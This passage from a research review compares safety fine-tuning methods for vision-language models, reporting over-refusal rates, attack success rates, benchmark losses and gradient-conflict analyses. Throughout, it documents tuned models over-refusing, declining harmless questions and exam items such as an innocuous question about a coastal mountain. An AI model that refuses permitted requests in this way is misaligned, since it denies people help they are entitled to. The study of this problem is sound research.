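| Hardest half, equal benign data | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
| Random half, safety data only | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Random half, equal benign data | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Adding one benign example per safety example cut over-refusal substantially, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points. But the models still refused far more harmless prompts than before tuning, even though the benign examples closely resembled the test prompts. The 3B model refused jailbreak-like harmless prompts at least 3.5 times as often as before tuning.

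The benign half of the training data contained only jailbreak-like prompts, but training on it also reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts by more than half in all four comparisons. This suggests that a small benign set should focus on requests the model is likely to misjudge.

Gupta and colleagues also trained each model on the same number of plain harmless prompts, with no safety examples. Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts rose by 3 to 10 points, compared with about 60 to 76 points after training on the hardest safety examples, so fine-tuning itself caused only a small part of the larger increase.

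The experiment tests only two ratios, zero and one to one, so it can't establish the best ratio. Its models also have no vision component, and the prompts they had to tell apart were unusually similar. A lower ratio might be enough for a developer whose users rarely write long role-play prompts.

### MOSSBench results on newer models

MOSSBench is a more direct test for vision-language models. It pairs 300 harmless requests with pictures. Some pictures look riskier than they are, some requests mention a harm in order to prevent it, and others are easy to misread as harmful. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it to test the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, and *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* used it to test the standard 8B version and VisionReasoner-7B.

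| Model | Safety tuning | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | VLGuard | 27.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | VLGuard | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Think-in-Safety | 21.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | SafeGRPO | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 120 refusals, with sensitive benign requests | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 120 refusals, without them | 15.3 | 91.3 |
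| VisionReasoner-7B | 240 refusals, with sensitive benign requests | 2.3 | 13.0 |

The 95.0% figure probably comes from a run without added benign data. Rong and colleagues' appendix lists the learning rate, the batch size and three passes over the data, but doesn't mention added benign examples. The run without sensitive benign requests had a refusal rate of 91.3%, which also shows that missing benign data can produce a rate this high. Rong and colleagues do say that they followed VLGuard's standard fine-tuning method, which could mean they included the usual 5,000 benign examples.

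Another possible cause is that these are reasoning models. VLGuard's answers contain no reasoning, so tuning on them could teach a model to respond without first working out whether a request is harmful. Tuning on Think-in-Safety, whose examples include reasoning about safety, caused less over-refusal, but the rate was still 64.0%, about three times the original.

SafeGRPO avoided an increase in refusals by rewarding correct answers to harmless requests. Rong and colleagues labeled about 3,000 pairs of images and instructions from VLGuard and two other datasets as safe or unsafe. During training, the model wrote several responses to each pair. Part of the reward depended on whether the model judged the pair correctly and then refused or answered accordingly, so refusing a harmless request earned nothing for that part. On harmful requests, the 8B model's average safety score was 99.0 out of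 100, compared with 97.0 after VLGuard tuning. However, SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning and takes more work than adding refusals to a dataset.

#### Sensitive requests with helpful answers

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* used only ordinary fine-tuning, but with 1,400 benign requests and 120 refusals, or about 12 to one. Many of the benign requests resembled the harmful ones. For example, answering which person in a picture is the researcher would require a stereotype if the picture gave no clue, so the benign version said that the person on the left headed a research project. The base model answered each benign request, and the researchers kept only correct answers that were not refusals. Training on these answers reinforced what the model already did well.

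Removing these benign requests led to over-refusal well beyond MOSSBench. The model refused 68.0% of harmless requests to locate something on a sensitive topic and 100% of the harmless versions of the stereotype questions, compared with 3.7% and 1.3% when the benign requests were included. The run still had about 13 ordinary localization examples for each refusal, but these did not stop the model from refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

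Including the benign requests in training made the model less safe, though how much varied widely by topic. Refusals of directly harmful localization requests fell from 99.8% to 96.5%, but refusals of requests that would lead a robot to cause harm fell from 100% to 68.9%. The model trained without benign data refused requests almost indiscriminately, so these drops overstate the loss in safety.

The increase in refusals from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench was uneven. Refusals did not rise for pictures that look riskier than they are. They rose from 17% to 28% for requests that mention a harm in order to prevent it, and from 9% to 26% for requests that are easy to misread. The tuned model also refused more of MOSSBench's matching harmful requests, 85.2% instead of 73.8%. Calculated from these rates, d′ was about 1.7 both before and after tuning. VisionReasoner's d′ also stayed steady, at about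 2. On this test, tuning made both models more cautious but barely improved their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

That was still better than the result of writing safety instructions into Qwen3-VL's system prompt. A general instruction to refuse dangerous requests raised MOSSBench refusals to 27.7%. Adding instructions for how to refuse a localization request raised them to 40.3%, and the model still complied with most harmful requests of that kind.

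### Reacting to wording instead of harm

Chen and colleagues criticize safety fine-tuning on more basic grounds, calling it a "safety mirage". In VLGuard, harmful and harmless requests tend to be worded differently. A model can therefore fit the training data partly by associating certain wording with refusal, without learning what makes a request harmful. Such a model would do well on test questions worded like the training data, but rewording could make it refuse a harmless question or comply with a harmful one. Chen and colleagues observed both effects in mixed and post-hoc models.

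This criticism helps explain why benign data have limits. Ordinary examples teach the model to answer most requests, but it will still associate certain wording with refusal unless some of those examples share the wording of the harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning as a remedy. Unlike Chakraborty and colleagues' version, theirs gives the model no refusals to imitate. They tested two versions, NPO and RMU. NPO lowers the probability of unwanted outputs relative to the original model. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material toward a random direction, so that the model can't use it to write a relevant answer. Both also train on harmless examples to preserve normal behavior. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original wording of the test questions. Lower numbers are better.

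| Method | VLGuard ASR (%) | SPA-VL ASR (%) | SPA-VL, harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.3 | 46.4 | 14.7 |
| Mixed tuning | 0.2 | 14.3 | 68.7 |
| Post-hoc tuning | 0.2 | 13.6 | 60.4 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 17.7 | 18.1 |

Unlearning nearly eliminated the extra refusals on SPA-VL, and ASR there was about four points higher than with refusal tuning. But the RMU model explicitly refused fewer than 5% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94% of them. The refusal rate would not count any irrelevant answers it also gave to harmless questions. The model's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each of four standard tests of questions about pictures, so it can't have given irrelevant answers to ordinary questions often, but those tests contain few sensitive questions. An irrelevant answer is also less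 useful than a refusal to someone who needs to know why the model won't help.

### Benign data in mixed tuning

Mixed tuning needs no extra benign data, because the visual instruction tuning set is already almost entirely harmless requests with helpful answers. With LLaVA-1.5 and VLGuard, the model trains on about 330 ordinary examples for each refusal, compared with 2.5 in the usual post-hoc run. A developer doesn't have to choose a ratio and can't accidentally leave out the benign data, as probably happened in some of the post-hoc runs with the worst over-refusal.

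In tests, models given safety examples during visual instruction tuning (mixed models) refuse far fewer harmless requests than models trained afterward on safety data alone. They refuse only slightly and inconsistently fewer than models trained afterward on both safety and benign data. Mixed models had a small advantage on XSTest, but it disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared four pairs of models on SPA-VL's pictures. On VLGuard's harmless questions, the mixed model refused more often in both fully trained pairs (4.5% against 2.7% for the 7B model) and slightly less often in both LoRA pairs.

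A ratio more than 130 times as high brought little improvement. One explanation is that the first few thousand ordinary examples provide most of the benefit. Another is that LLaVA's training data contain few harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and more ordinary examples can't make up for that. The localization experiments support the second explanation, although they used post-hoc tuning and a different model.

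If it is right, a mixed run would benefit from sensitive but harmless requests as much as a post-hoc run does. Adding 1,400 of them to LLaVA's data would increase its size by about 0.2% and have almost no effect on training time. VLGuard's refusals had a large effect at a similar share of the data, so this small addition might be enough. Training one mixed model with these requests and one without, then comparing them on MOSSBench, would test this.

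## Tests of general capability before and after safety tuning

Safety tuning barely changes LLaVA-1.5's scores on the older benchmarks. Mixed tuning seems to raise them slightly, but retraining without safety examples raises them nearly as much. Some newer models lose 10 points or more after post-hoc tuning. Part of that drop comes from refusals and badly formatted answers, so the models have forgotten less than the drop suggests. Another part probably comes from tuning on ordinary examples that don't match a model's original training data, which its developer may never have released.

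### Four benchmarks on the first models

The claim that the repair is nearly free comes from Zong and colleagues, who tested their models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary science to law, with no pictures.
- AlpacaEval has general written instructions. ChatGPT compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. They used the first 300 instructions.
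- ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from school science, many of them with pictures.
- VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about photographs. The model writes a short answer, and the score depends on how well it matches the answers of ten people.

The table gives the average of the four scores. The second column of figures is for models retrained after harmful samples were removed from LLaVA's data, with no safety examples added.

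| Model | No safety data | Cleaned data only | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 | 56.3 | 56.5 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 53.5 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.3 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 47.7 | – | 50.5 | 49.1 |

The only decline after safety tuning is 0.2 points, for the 13B model tuned post hoc. Visual instruction tuning itself lowers scores far more. Vicuna-7B scores 48.6 on MMLU, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built from it by visual instruction tuning, scores 36.5. The version with safety examples mixed into that tuning scores 37.7.

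The 7B LoRA version improved the most, by nearly 3 points under either method. MiniGPT-v2 also improved, but about 70% of its gain under either method comes from AlpacaEval, where the mixed version scored 46.5, up from 38.7. VLGuard's answers, which GPT-4V wrote, may have taught the model a style that ChatGPT prefers. With mixing, MiniGPT-v2's scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

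### Retraining without safety examples

The gains from mixing are weak evidence that safety examples help general capability, because cleaning the data alone produced gains almost as large. For the fully trained 7B model, mixing raised the average by 1.3 points over the released LLaVA-1.5, and cleaning alone raised it by 1.1. At 13B, the gains were 1.2 and 0.9.

Removing 247 of 665,000 samples is unlikely to make a model noticeably more capable. The more likely reason for the higher average is that the baseline is the released model, which another group trained, while Zong and colleagues trained the mixed and cleaned versions themselves. Differences in software, hardware or the order of the examples could easily shift the average by a point. The fairest baseline would be a model they had retrained on the original data, but the paper doesn't include one.

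The mixed models score 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than the cleaned models in three cases and 1.7 points higher in the fourth, the 7B LoRA version. More than half of the 1.7-point gap comes from one test, VizWiz. These results support the claim that mixing does not lower scores on these tests, but they give little reason to think it makes a model more capable.

The paper reports one score per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. AlpacaEval used only 300 instructions, so its sampling error is nearly 3 points, which alone adds about 0.7 points of error to the four-test average. This is larger than the gap between the mixed and cleaned models in every case except the 7B LoRA version.

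Post-hoc tuning allows a cleaner comparison because it starts from existing weights instead of repeating the main training. At 13B, the average fell by 0.2 points with full training and rose by 0.2 with LoRA. The 7B LoRA version gained more, mainly on AlpacaEval and VizWiz. The 5,000 benign examples in its tuning data may have helped on VizWiz by providing extra training on LLaVA's own data. The average of ScienceQA and VizWiz was 61.4 before tuning, 61.6 after tuning on VLGuard alone, and 62.8 when the benign examples were included.

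### Human preferences between open-ended answers

Three of the four benchmarks require only a letter or a few words as an answer, so they show little about the quality of longer answers. The blind human comparison by Zong and colleagues is a better guide. Its raters also chose between the original and tuned models' answers to 30 harmless VLGuard questions.

| Tuned version preferred to the original (%) | Mixed | Post-hoc |
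|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 46.7 | 52.0 |

A score of 50% means the raters had no overall preference. In every pair, they favored the post-hoc version slightly more than the mixed version, although the mixed version scored higher on the benchmarks. But with only 30 questions, a score could easily shift by 9 points by chance. The test rules out a severe loss of quality but not a modest one.

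GPT-4V compared its own answers to all 558 harmless questions in the VLGuard test set with each model's answers. It preferred the 7B model's answer 18.8% of the time before safety tuning, 19.0% after post-hoc tuning and 20.8% after mixing. For the 13B model, the figures were 21.5%, 21.4% and 21.4%. These comparisons may slightly favor the tuned models because GPT-4V also wrote the answers in VLGuard's training set. The test questions come from the same sources as the training examples, so these results don't show how the models handle less familiar requests.

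### Models whose original training data are closed

LLaVA-1.5 is unusually easy to repair with safety tuning because its training data are public, so a developer can draw benign examples from them. Wang and colleagues used the same set of about 5,000 LLaVA-1.5 examples for every model they tuned, including LLaVA-NeXT and Yi-VL, whose training data are not public.

The table compares tuning on VLGuard with tuning on their refusals of harmless biomedical questions.

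| Model | VizWiz before (%) | VizWiz, VLGuard (%) | VizWiz, biomedical refusals (%) | ScienceQA before (%) | ScienceQA, VLGuard (%) | ScienceQA, biomedical refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 65.0 | 53.2 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 66.2 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 73.1 |

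LLaVA-1.5's scores changed little, except that the 13B model lost about 2 points on ScienceQA. LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral lost nearly 12 points on VizWiz and 4 on ScienceQA after VLGuard tuning.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger losses occurred because the ordinary examples didn't match the models' original data. Two details support this. The two sets of refusals differ greatly in content but lowered LLaVA-NeXT's scores by similar amounts, which suggests a cause the runs had in common. And after tuning, LLaVA-NeXT's VizWiz score was close to LLaVA-1.5's, perhaps because training on the older model's data made it answer more like that model.

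Yi-VL fits this pattern less well, because its VizWiz score fell far more with the biomedical refusals than with VLGuard, and its ScienceQA score rose with both. The groups of models also differed in training software, which could have affected the results. Researchers could isolate the cause by tuning LLaVA-NeXT on the 5,000 ordinary examples without refusals. If its VizWiz score still fell by 10 points or more, the safety data would not be the cause.

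These results matter to anyone who wants to make a downloaded model safer. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data, so users cannot mix safety examples into that data or use it in post-hoc tuning, where it would be the best source of benign examples. Public substitutes may make the model refuse less often but also make its answers worse. Text-only Alpaca examples caused no such loss in LLaVA-1.5, whose average on ScienceQA and VizWiz stayed at 61.5. But LLaVA-1.5 is an older model, and a stronger one could lose more by imitating weak answers.

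One way around the problem is to let the model produce its own benign data, as *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* does. The paper also includes ordinary localization examples from a public dataset and trains only the language model, leaving the image encoder and projector frozen.

On PointArena, a capability test with 982 requests to point to something in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.5% before safety tuning and 65.4% after it, and no individual skill changed by more than 3.5 points. VisionReasoner-7B rose from 62.4% to 64.1%. The versions that learned to refuse with placeholder coordinates scored 64.9% and 63.5%.

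This result is good evidence that safety tuning can preserve a skill without the original training data. It doesn't show that the model's own answers preserved the skill, because the ordinary localization examples trained it directly. PointArena also doesn't measure losses in reading charts, solving problems or writing long answers.

### A score far below chance

Lee and colleagues reported the largest loss in general capability. They tuned their Llama-2 vision-language model on VLGuard after visual instruction tuning, apparently with no added benign data. They tested it on MMBench and SEEDBench, which have four-option questions, and on MME, which has two-option questions.

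| Model | MMBench (%) | MME (%) | SEEDBench (%) | Reported average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixed | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.1 |
| Post-hoc | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 | 42.3 |

The post-hoc model lost 5.2 points on MMBench and 2.8 on SEEDBench. Without MME, its average would have fallen by 4 points instead of 22.

To score only 2.0%, the model must have given answers that the scoring method could not match to either of the two options. Lee and colleagues suggest that it lost knowledge from the earlier training, but forgetting can't account for so low a score. A model that had forgotten everything about pictures could score about 50% by guessing.

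The model may have refused to answer MME questions, or it may have answered them in whole sentences. The appendix shows it refusing an innocuous question about how a coastal mountain formed. Whole sentences would also lower the score, because the benchmark requires an exact match with the expected answer. VLGuard contains no one-word replies. Its helpful answers average 37 words, and its refusals are longer. Counting the refusals among the model's MME answers would distinguish the two explanations.

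Formatting alone can produce an equally extreme score. Wang and colleagues first measured 5.0% for the untuned Yi-VL on VizWiz because it ended most answers with stray periods and line breaks. After they removed these, the score was 66.2%. If they had kept the first figure, VLGuard tuning might have appeared to raise the score by more than 50 points instead of lowering it by 7.

MME scores also dropped sharply after another kind of safety training. Lee and colleagues trained a model based on Tulu-2, another chat model, to prefer safer answers from SPA-VL. Its MME score fell from 63.2% to 50.2%, but MMBench fell by only 1 point and SEEDBench rose slightly. A general loss of visual ability should have lowered all three scores.

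The model built on Vicuna showed a similar pattern, averaging 61.1% without safety data, 60.9% with mixing and 39.9% with post-hoc tuning. The weight averaging that Lee and colleagues used against over-refusal brought the Llama-2 version back to 61.6%, but it raised the Vicuna version only to 49.4%, recovering less than half of the points lost.

### Harder benchmarks and newer models

Ding and colleagues found losses even in LLaVA-1.5 when they used three more demanding tests. MMStar has 1,500 questions that a model can't answer without the picture. MMMU has expert-level questions on academic subjects, some with several pictures. The third test is the part of MMT-Bench in which every question has several pictures.

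For LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed and post-hoc tuning lowered scores on the first two tests by about the same amount, between 2 and 4 points. On MMT-Bench, the score fell from 50.5% to 37.4% with mixed tuning and to 45.0% with post-hoc tuning. This is the only result here in which mixing clearly did more damage than tuning afterward. It is hard to explain, since the mixed run included all of LLaVA's ordinary data. Those data and VLGuard have at most one picture per conversation, so neither method trained the model for a test like MMT-Bench. Like the original study, the comparison has no retrained baseline.

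The next table gives the average over the three tests for each of four models. The text-only data are refusals and ordinary answers from a safety dataset, which Ding and colleagues paired with a plain black image. For the last column, they had a larger model rewrite VLGuard's refusals to begin with reasoning about why the request is unsafe.

| Model | Before (%) | Text-only safety data (%) | VLGuard, post-hoc (%) | VLGuard with reasoning (%) |
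|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.3 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.5 | 56.5 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.3 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 64.1 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 60.8 |

Post-hoc tuning on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 11 points and InternVL2.5's by fewer than 2. Training settings may explain much of this difference. Ding and colleagues tuned InternVL2.5 themselves, with a low learning rate, but used a Qwen2-VL model that the VLSBench team had already tuned.

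Most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry". The models had refused ordinary exam-style questions, and the benchmarks counted each refusal as a mistake. Pictures seem to have triggered many of the refusals. Attaching a blank white image to harmless instructions raised the tuned Qwen2-VL's refusal rate from 18% to 42%.

The reasoned answers reduced the loss in every model. The comparison is least reliable for Qwen2-VL, because the two tuned versions came from different groups. For InternVL2.5, where the settings were the same, reasoning recovered only half a point. The reasoning model MiMo-VL recovered 16 points. Ding and colleagues had already added a written thought process to MiMo-VL's VLGuard examples in both runs, so a complete absence of reasoning in the training data can't explain why the first run did so badly.

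A small amount of suitable general data also helped. InternVL2.5 averaged 60.5% on five benchmarks before tuning and 58.5% after tuning on VLGuard with reasoning. Adding 500 general examples from a collection made for multi-image questions raised the average to 60.1%, while adding thousands of examples from other sources raised it to 59.7%. Most of the gap between these two results came from MuirBench, which also tests multi-image questions. There, the 500 examples recovered the full loss and the larger set recovered less than a third. For capability, as for over-refusal, examples close to the skill at risk seem to help more than a larger random sample.

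Training on safety data doesn't have to reduce general capability. When Ding and colleagues tuned InternVL2.5 on their own safety set, which had two pictures per request and reasoned answers, its average benchmark score rose to 61.3%. A version with "I'm sorry" refusals scored 0.8 to 2.2 points lower on three of the benchmarks.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, also found small losses in most cases. Their dataset has 53,101 requests with pictures, 46% of them safe, and it often pairs the same words with one picture that makes them harmful and another that doesn't. For each request, they collected answers from nine models and kept the one with the best combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness. They then tuned three finished models on 20,000 of these examples in a single pass.

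| Model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | MathVision before (%) | MathVision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.9 | 46.7 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.8 | 55.5 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.3 | 64.6 | 55.2 | 49.8 |

The average covers MMStar, RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) and MathVision (math problems with diagrams). Qwen2-VL lost 0.3 points on MMStar, while the VLGuard-tuned version that Ding and colleagues tested lost 7.1, so a heavy loss is not inevitable for this model. Its MMStar score before tuning was 54.4% in one paper and 58.5% in the other. That difference in measurement is larger than many of the effects the papers report, so only the changes within each paper are worth comparing.

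Qwen3-VL's loss was almost entirely in math, the skill that depends most on long reasoning. Training it on other models' answers to everyday requests may have weakened that reasoning. A second stage of training, which taught the model to prefer better answers and to match them to the right picture, restored its MathVision score to 54.3%. When the second stage used each of four other preference datasets instead, the score was between 44.5% and 49.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method causes no notable decline, which is fair for the final model but understates the loss after the first stage.

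### What the benchmarks leave out

A model can become less useful after safety tuning even if its benchmark scores stay steady. It answers multiple-choice questions with a letter and short-answer questions with a word or two. Few of these questions concern drugs, weapons, medicine or people's private lives, so they seldom trigger refusals from an overcautious model.

A model can score well on general capability tests and still respond poorly to harmless requests. The clearest example is the experiment with VLGuard alone, in which Zong and colleagues found no loss on ScienceQA and VizWiz, although the tuned model refused most of the safe XSTest questions. In tests by Ding and colleagues, InternVL2.5 lost fewer than 2 points but stopped responding appropriately to about a third of harmless requests in MSSBench. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, the version of Qwen3-VL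 that never saw safety examples with text answers had the highest PointArena score, 68.2%, but refused more than half of MOSSBench's harmless requests.

Benchmark scores count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they don't distinguish an overcautious model from one that has lost a skill. An overcautious model needs harmless training examples that resemble the questions it refused, while a model that has lost a skill needs more practice in that skill. Researchers could separate the two problems by reporting how many answers were refusals, how many had the wrong format and how many were otherwise wrong.

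## Measurements inside the models and theory about the order of training

The order of training matters when learning one task undoes another. Mixed tuning with very few refusals can work only if learning to answer ordinary questions about pictures barely interferes with learning to refuse harmful requests. Post-hoc tuning is less exposed to that interference because the model trains on the refusals last. Measurements inside the models show that visual instruction tuning and safety tuning change them in different ways, but no study seems to have directly measured whether the two conflict.

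### Two objectives and one training step

Training lowers the average loss on its examples. Let I be that loss for the ordinary instruction data, S the loss for the safety examples, and p the safety fraction. Mixed tuning minimizes

(1 − p) × I + p × S

Post-hoc tuning first minimizes I, then minimizes S starting from the resulting weights. If the second run includes benign data, it minimizes a blend of S and the loss on those data, with p at about 29% in the usual recipe.

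The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. Call the gradient of I u and the gradient of S v. One mixed step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η × [(1 − p)u + pv], which changes the safety loss by approximately

−η × [(1 − p)(u · v) + p|v|²]

The second term always lowers the safety loss, but p shrinks it. The first term depends on the dot product u · v, which is negative when the two tasks pull the weights in opposing directions. In that case the safety loss falls only if

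p / (1 − p) > c × |u| / |v|

where c measures the conflict, from 0 for perpendicular gradients to 1 for directly opposed ones. If the gradients are equally long, LLaVA-1.5's mixed run, with a safety fraction of 0.3%, can tolerate a conflict of only about 0.003. The post-hoc run can tolerate 0.4.

The gradients needn't be equally long, though. When a model gives refusals a low probability, v is large, so the corrective effect of the safety examples grows as refusal weakens. With a conflict of 0.1, the mixed run would stop becoming less safe once v was about 33 times as long as u. Mixing in a small fraction of safety examples can therefore still help, but it can leave the model at a poor compromise. VLGuard's success on image tests with a safety fraction of 0.3% suggests that the conflict there is slight, probably because harmful requests and ordinary questions differ enough for a large model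 to treat them differently.

The same reasoning may explain why the mixed model in Lee and colleagues' experiments refused harmful requests with pictures but kept getting worse on harmful text. VLGuard has no text-only requests, so any improvement on text has to come from the picture examples. Once the model has learned those, v shrinks and so does their effect on text, while the ordinary data can keep weakening refusal of harmful text. In post-hoc tuning, no long run of ordinary training follows the refusal examples. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why Zong and colleagues' mixed model did well on text.

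Post-hoc tuning instead risks damaging the instruction-following ability. A step along −v changes I by about −η(u · v). If the first run ended close to a minimum of I, u is small, and so is this change. The remaining damage grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so a short, gentle safety run should do little damage and a heavy one much more.

### Measuring the conflict

To test this argument, researchers would have to compare the gradients from LLaVA's instruction data with those from VLGuard during training. Work on text-only models shows that such a measurement can easily mislead, because almost any two directions look perpendicular in a model with billions of weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all the weights,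 the cosines were around 0.006 even when the two were clearly related. In one module of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine was 0.029, but it rose to 0.119 over only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most.

Although a cosine of −0.006 is close to zero, it would be enough to outweigh the refusals in LLaVA-1.5's mixed run if the two gradients were equally long. An average over the whole model can also hide conflict in parts of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore compares the two gradients separately for each attention head, a small component that passes information between words.

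*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found clear conflict between the task and safety gradients, whose cosine stayed negative throughout a fine-tuning run. But a quarter of the data in that run was harmful, whereas visual instruction data contain almost no harmful examples.

Refusal can collapse even when researchers choose training data to limit conflict with safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of deliberately harmful training. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, it rose to 66.7%. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but that ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause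 it. The lowest-ranked examples may still have conflicted with safety to some degree, so the results are good evidence that conflict is not the whole cause, but they don't prove it was absent.

Curvature could explain how drift does damage without much conflict. The calculation above treats the loss as a straight slope, but if the safety loss curves sharply in some direction, even a small move in that direction can do harm. Guo and colleagues found that a single direction accounted on average for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in part of the last layer grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

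This growth in curvature could be a symptom of refusal failing, although they treat it as the cause. They calculate curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, and those gradients grow automatically when a model stops giving refusals a high probability.

### Which layers change during visual instruction tuning

Lee and colleagues looked for the loss of refusal in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They gave harmful text questions to Llama-2-Chat and to the vision-language model they had built from it, then compared the hidden states layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction.

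Values stayed close to 1 in the first layers and fell to about 0.2 in the deepest. They fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research on text-only models had linked to recognizing and refusing harmful requests. These layers began to drift early in training.

A layer's drift also reflects changes in the layers before it, so drift alone doesn't show that the layer matters for safety. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated visual instruction tuning with different groups of layers frozen. In the table, lower ASR and higher capability are better.

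| Frozen layers | ASR on text (%) | ASR with images (%) | Visual capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, and it didn't reduce capability. These were not the layers that had drifted most, so the size of the drift is a poor guide to where refusal is lost. Even with those layers frozen, the text ASR was about four times as high as the original chat model's 10.4%. In the version built on Vicuna, freezing lowered the text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%.

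The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the safety scores in the top row differ from those Lee and colleagues report elsewhere for the same Llama-2 model. There, its ASR was 54.4% on text and 96.2% with images. Compared with those scores, freezing lowered ASR by 13 points on text and 5 with images.

The small effect on requests with images makes sense, since freezing can't add a skill that the chat model never had. Freezing therefore can't replace safety examples with pictures.

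### Different changes, but not necessarily conflicting ones

Lee and colleagues also compared safety tuning with more visual training by tuning one copy of their finished vision-language model on VLGuard and another on conversations about images. On harmful text questions, the hidden states of the copy trained on image conversations stayed close to those of the starting model. In the safety-tuned copy, the similarity to the starting model's hidden states fell to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. They infer that the two kinds of training have divergent objectives and that combining them therefore gives poor results.

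The measurement supports the claim that the two kinds of training have different effects, but not that they conflict. Safety tuning is supposed to change how a model processes harmful questions, and more conversations about images are not, so this pattern would be expected even if the two didn't conflict. Similarity between hidden states also doesn't show whether one kind of training raises the other's loss. Measurements on harmless questions would be more informative, because large changes there would suggest that safety tuning interferes with ordinary answers. The paper's own remedy, averaging the weights of the two copies, kept most of both abilities in the Llama-2 model, which would be surprising if the two kinds of training strongly opposed each other.

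*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* includes harmless requests in a similar analysis. The researchers took each model's activations at the end of the prompt and averaged them over harmful AdvBench requests and over harmless Alpaca ones. The line from the harmless average, m₀, to the harmful average, m₁, is the model's refusal direction. The position of a new prompt with activation h is

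(h − m₀) · (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|²

which is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one.

Before safety tuning, harmful requests for coordinates lay close to the harmless average, while the same requests for a text answer were more spread out and extended further toward the harmful average. This matches the models' behavior, since they refused far more often when asked for text. Post-hoc tuning moved both sets of harmful requests toward the harmful average, with the largest shift in the requests for coordinates. Matched harmless requests stayed near 0. The pattern held for both models and all three kinds of harm.

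This is better evidence that safety tuning can be selective than Lee and colleagues' comparison, but the training data included many sensitive harmless requests with helpful answers. Training on refusals alone might well move harmless requests too. The result is also a correlation, and a request's position along this line could reflect the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, whether the model will refuse it, or both.

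### Forgetting or compliance bias

Researchers explain the loss of refusal in two main ways. Lee and colleagues describe it as the erosion of safety knowledge, a kind of forgetting. Wang and colleagues argue that the knowledge survives but that a compliance bias overrides it. The two explanations predict different things:

| | If the model has forgotten | If it has a compliance bias |
|---|---|---|
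| Safety examples needed for repair | Many, covering each kind of harm | Few, on almost any subject |
| Training on refusals of harmless questions | Little effect on harmful requests | Large effect on harmful requests |
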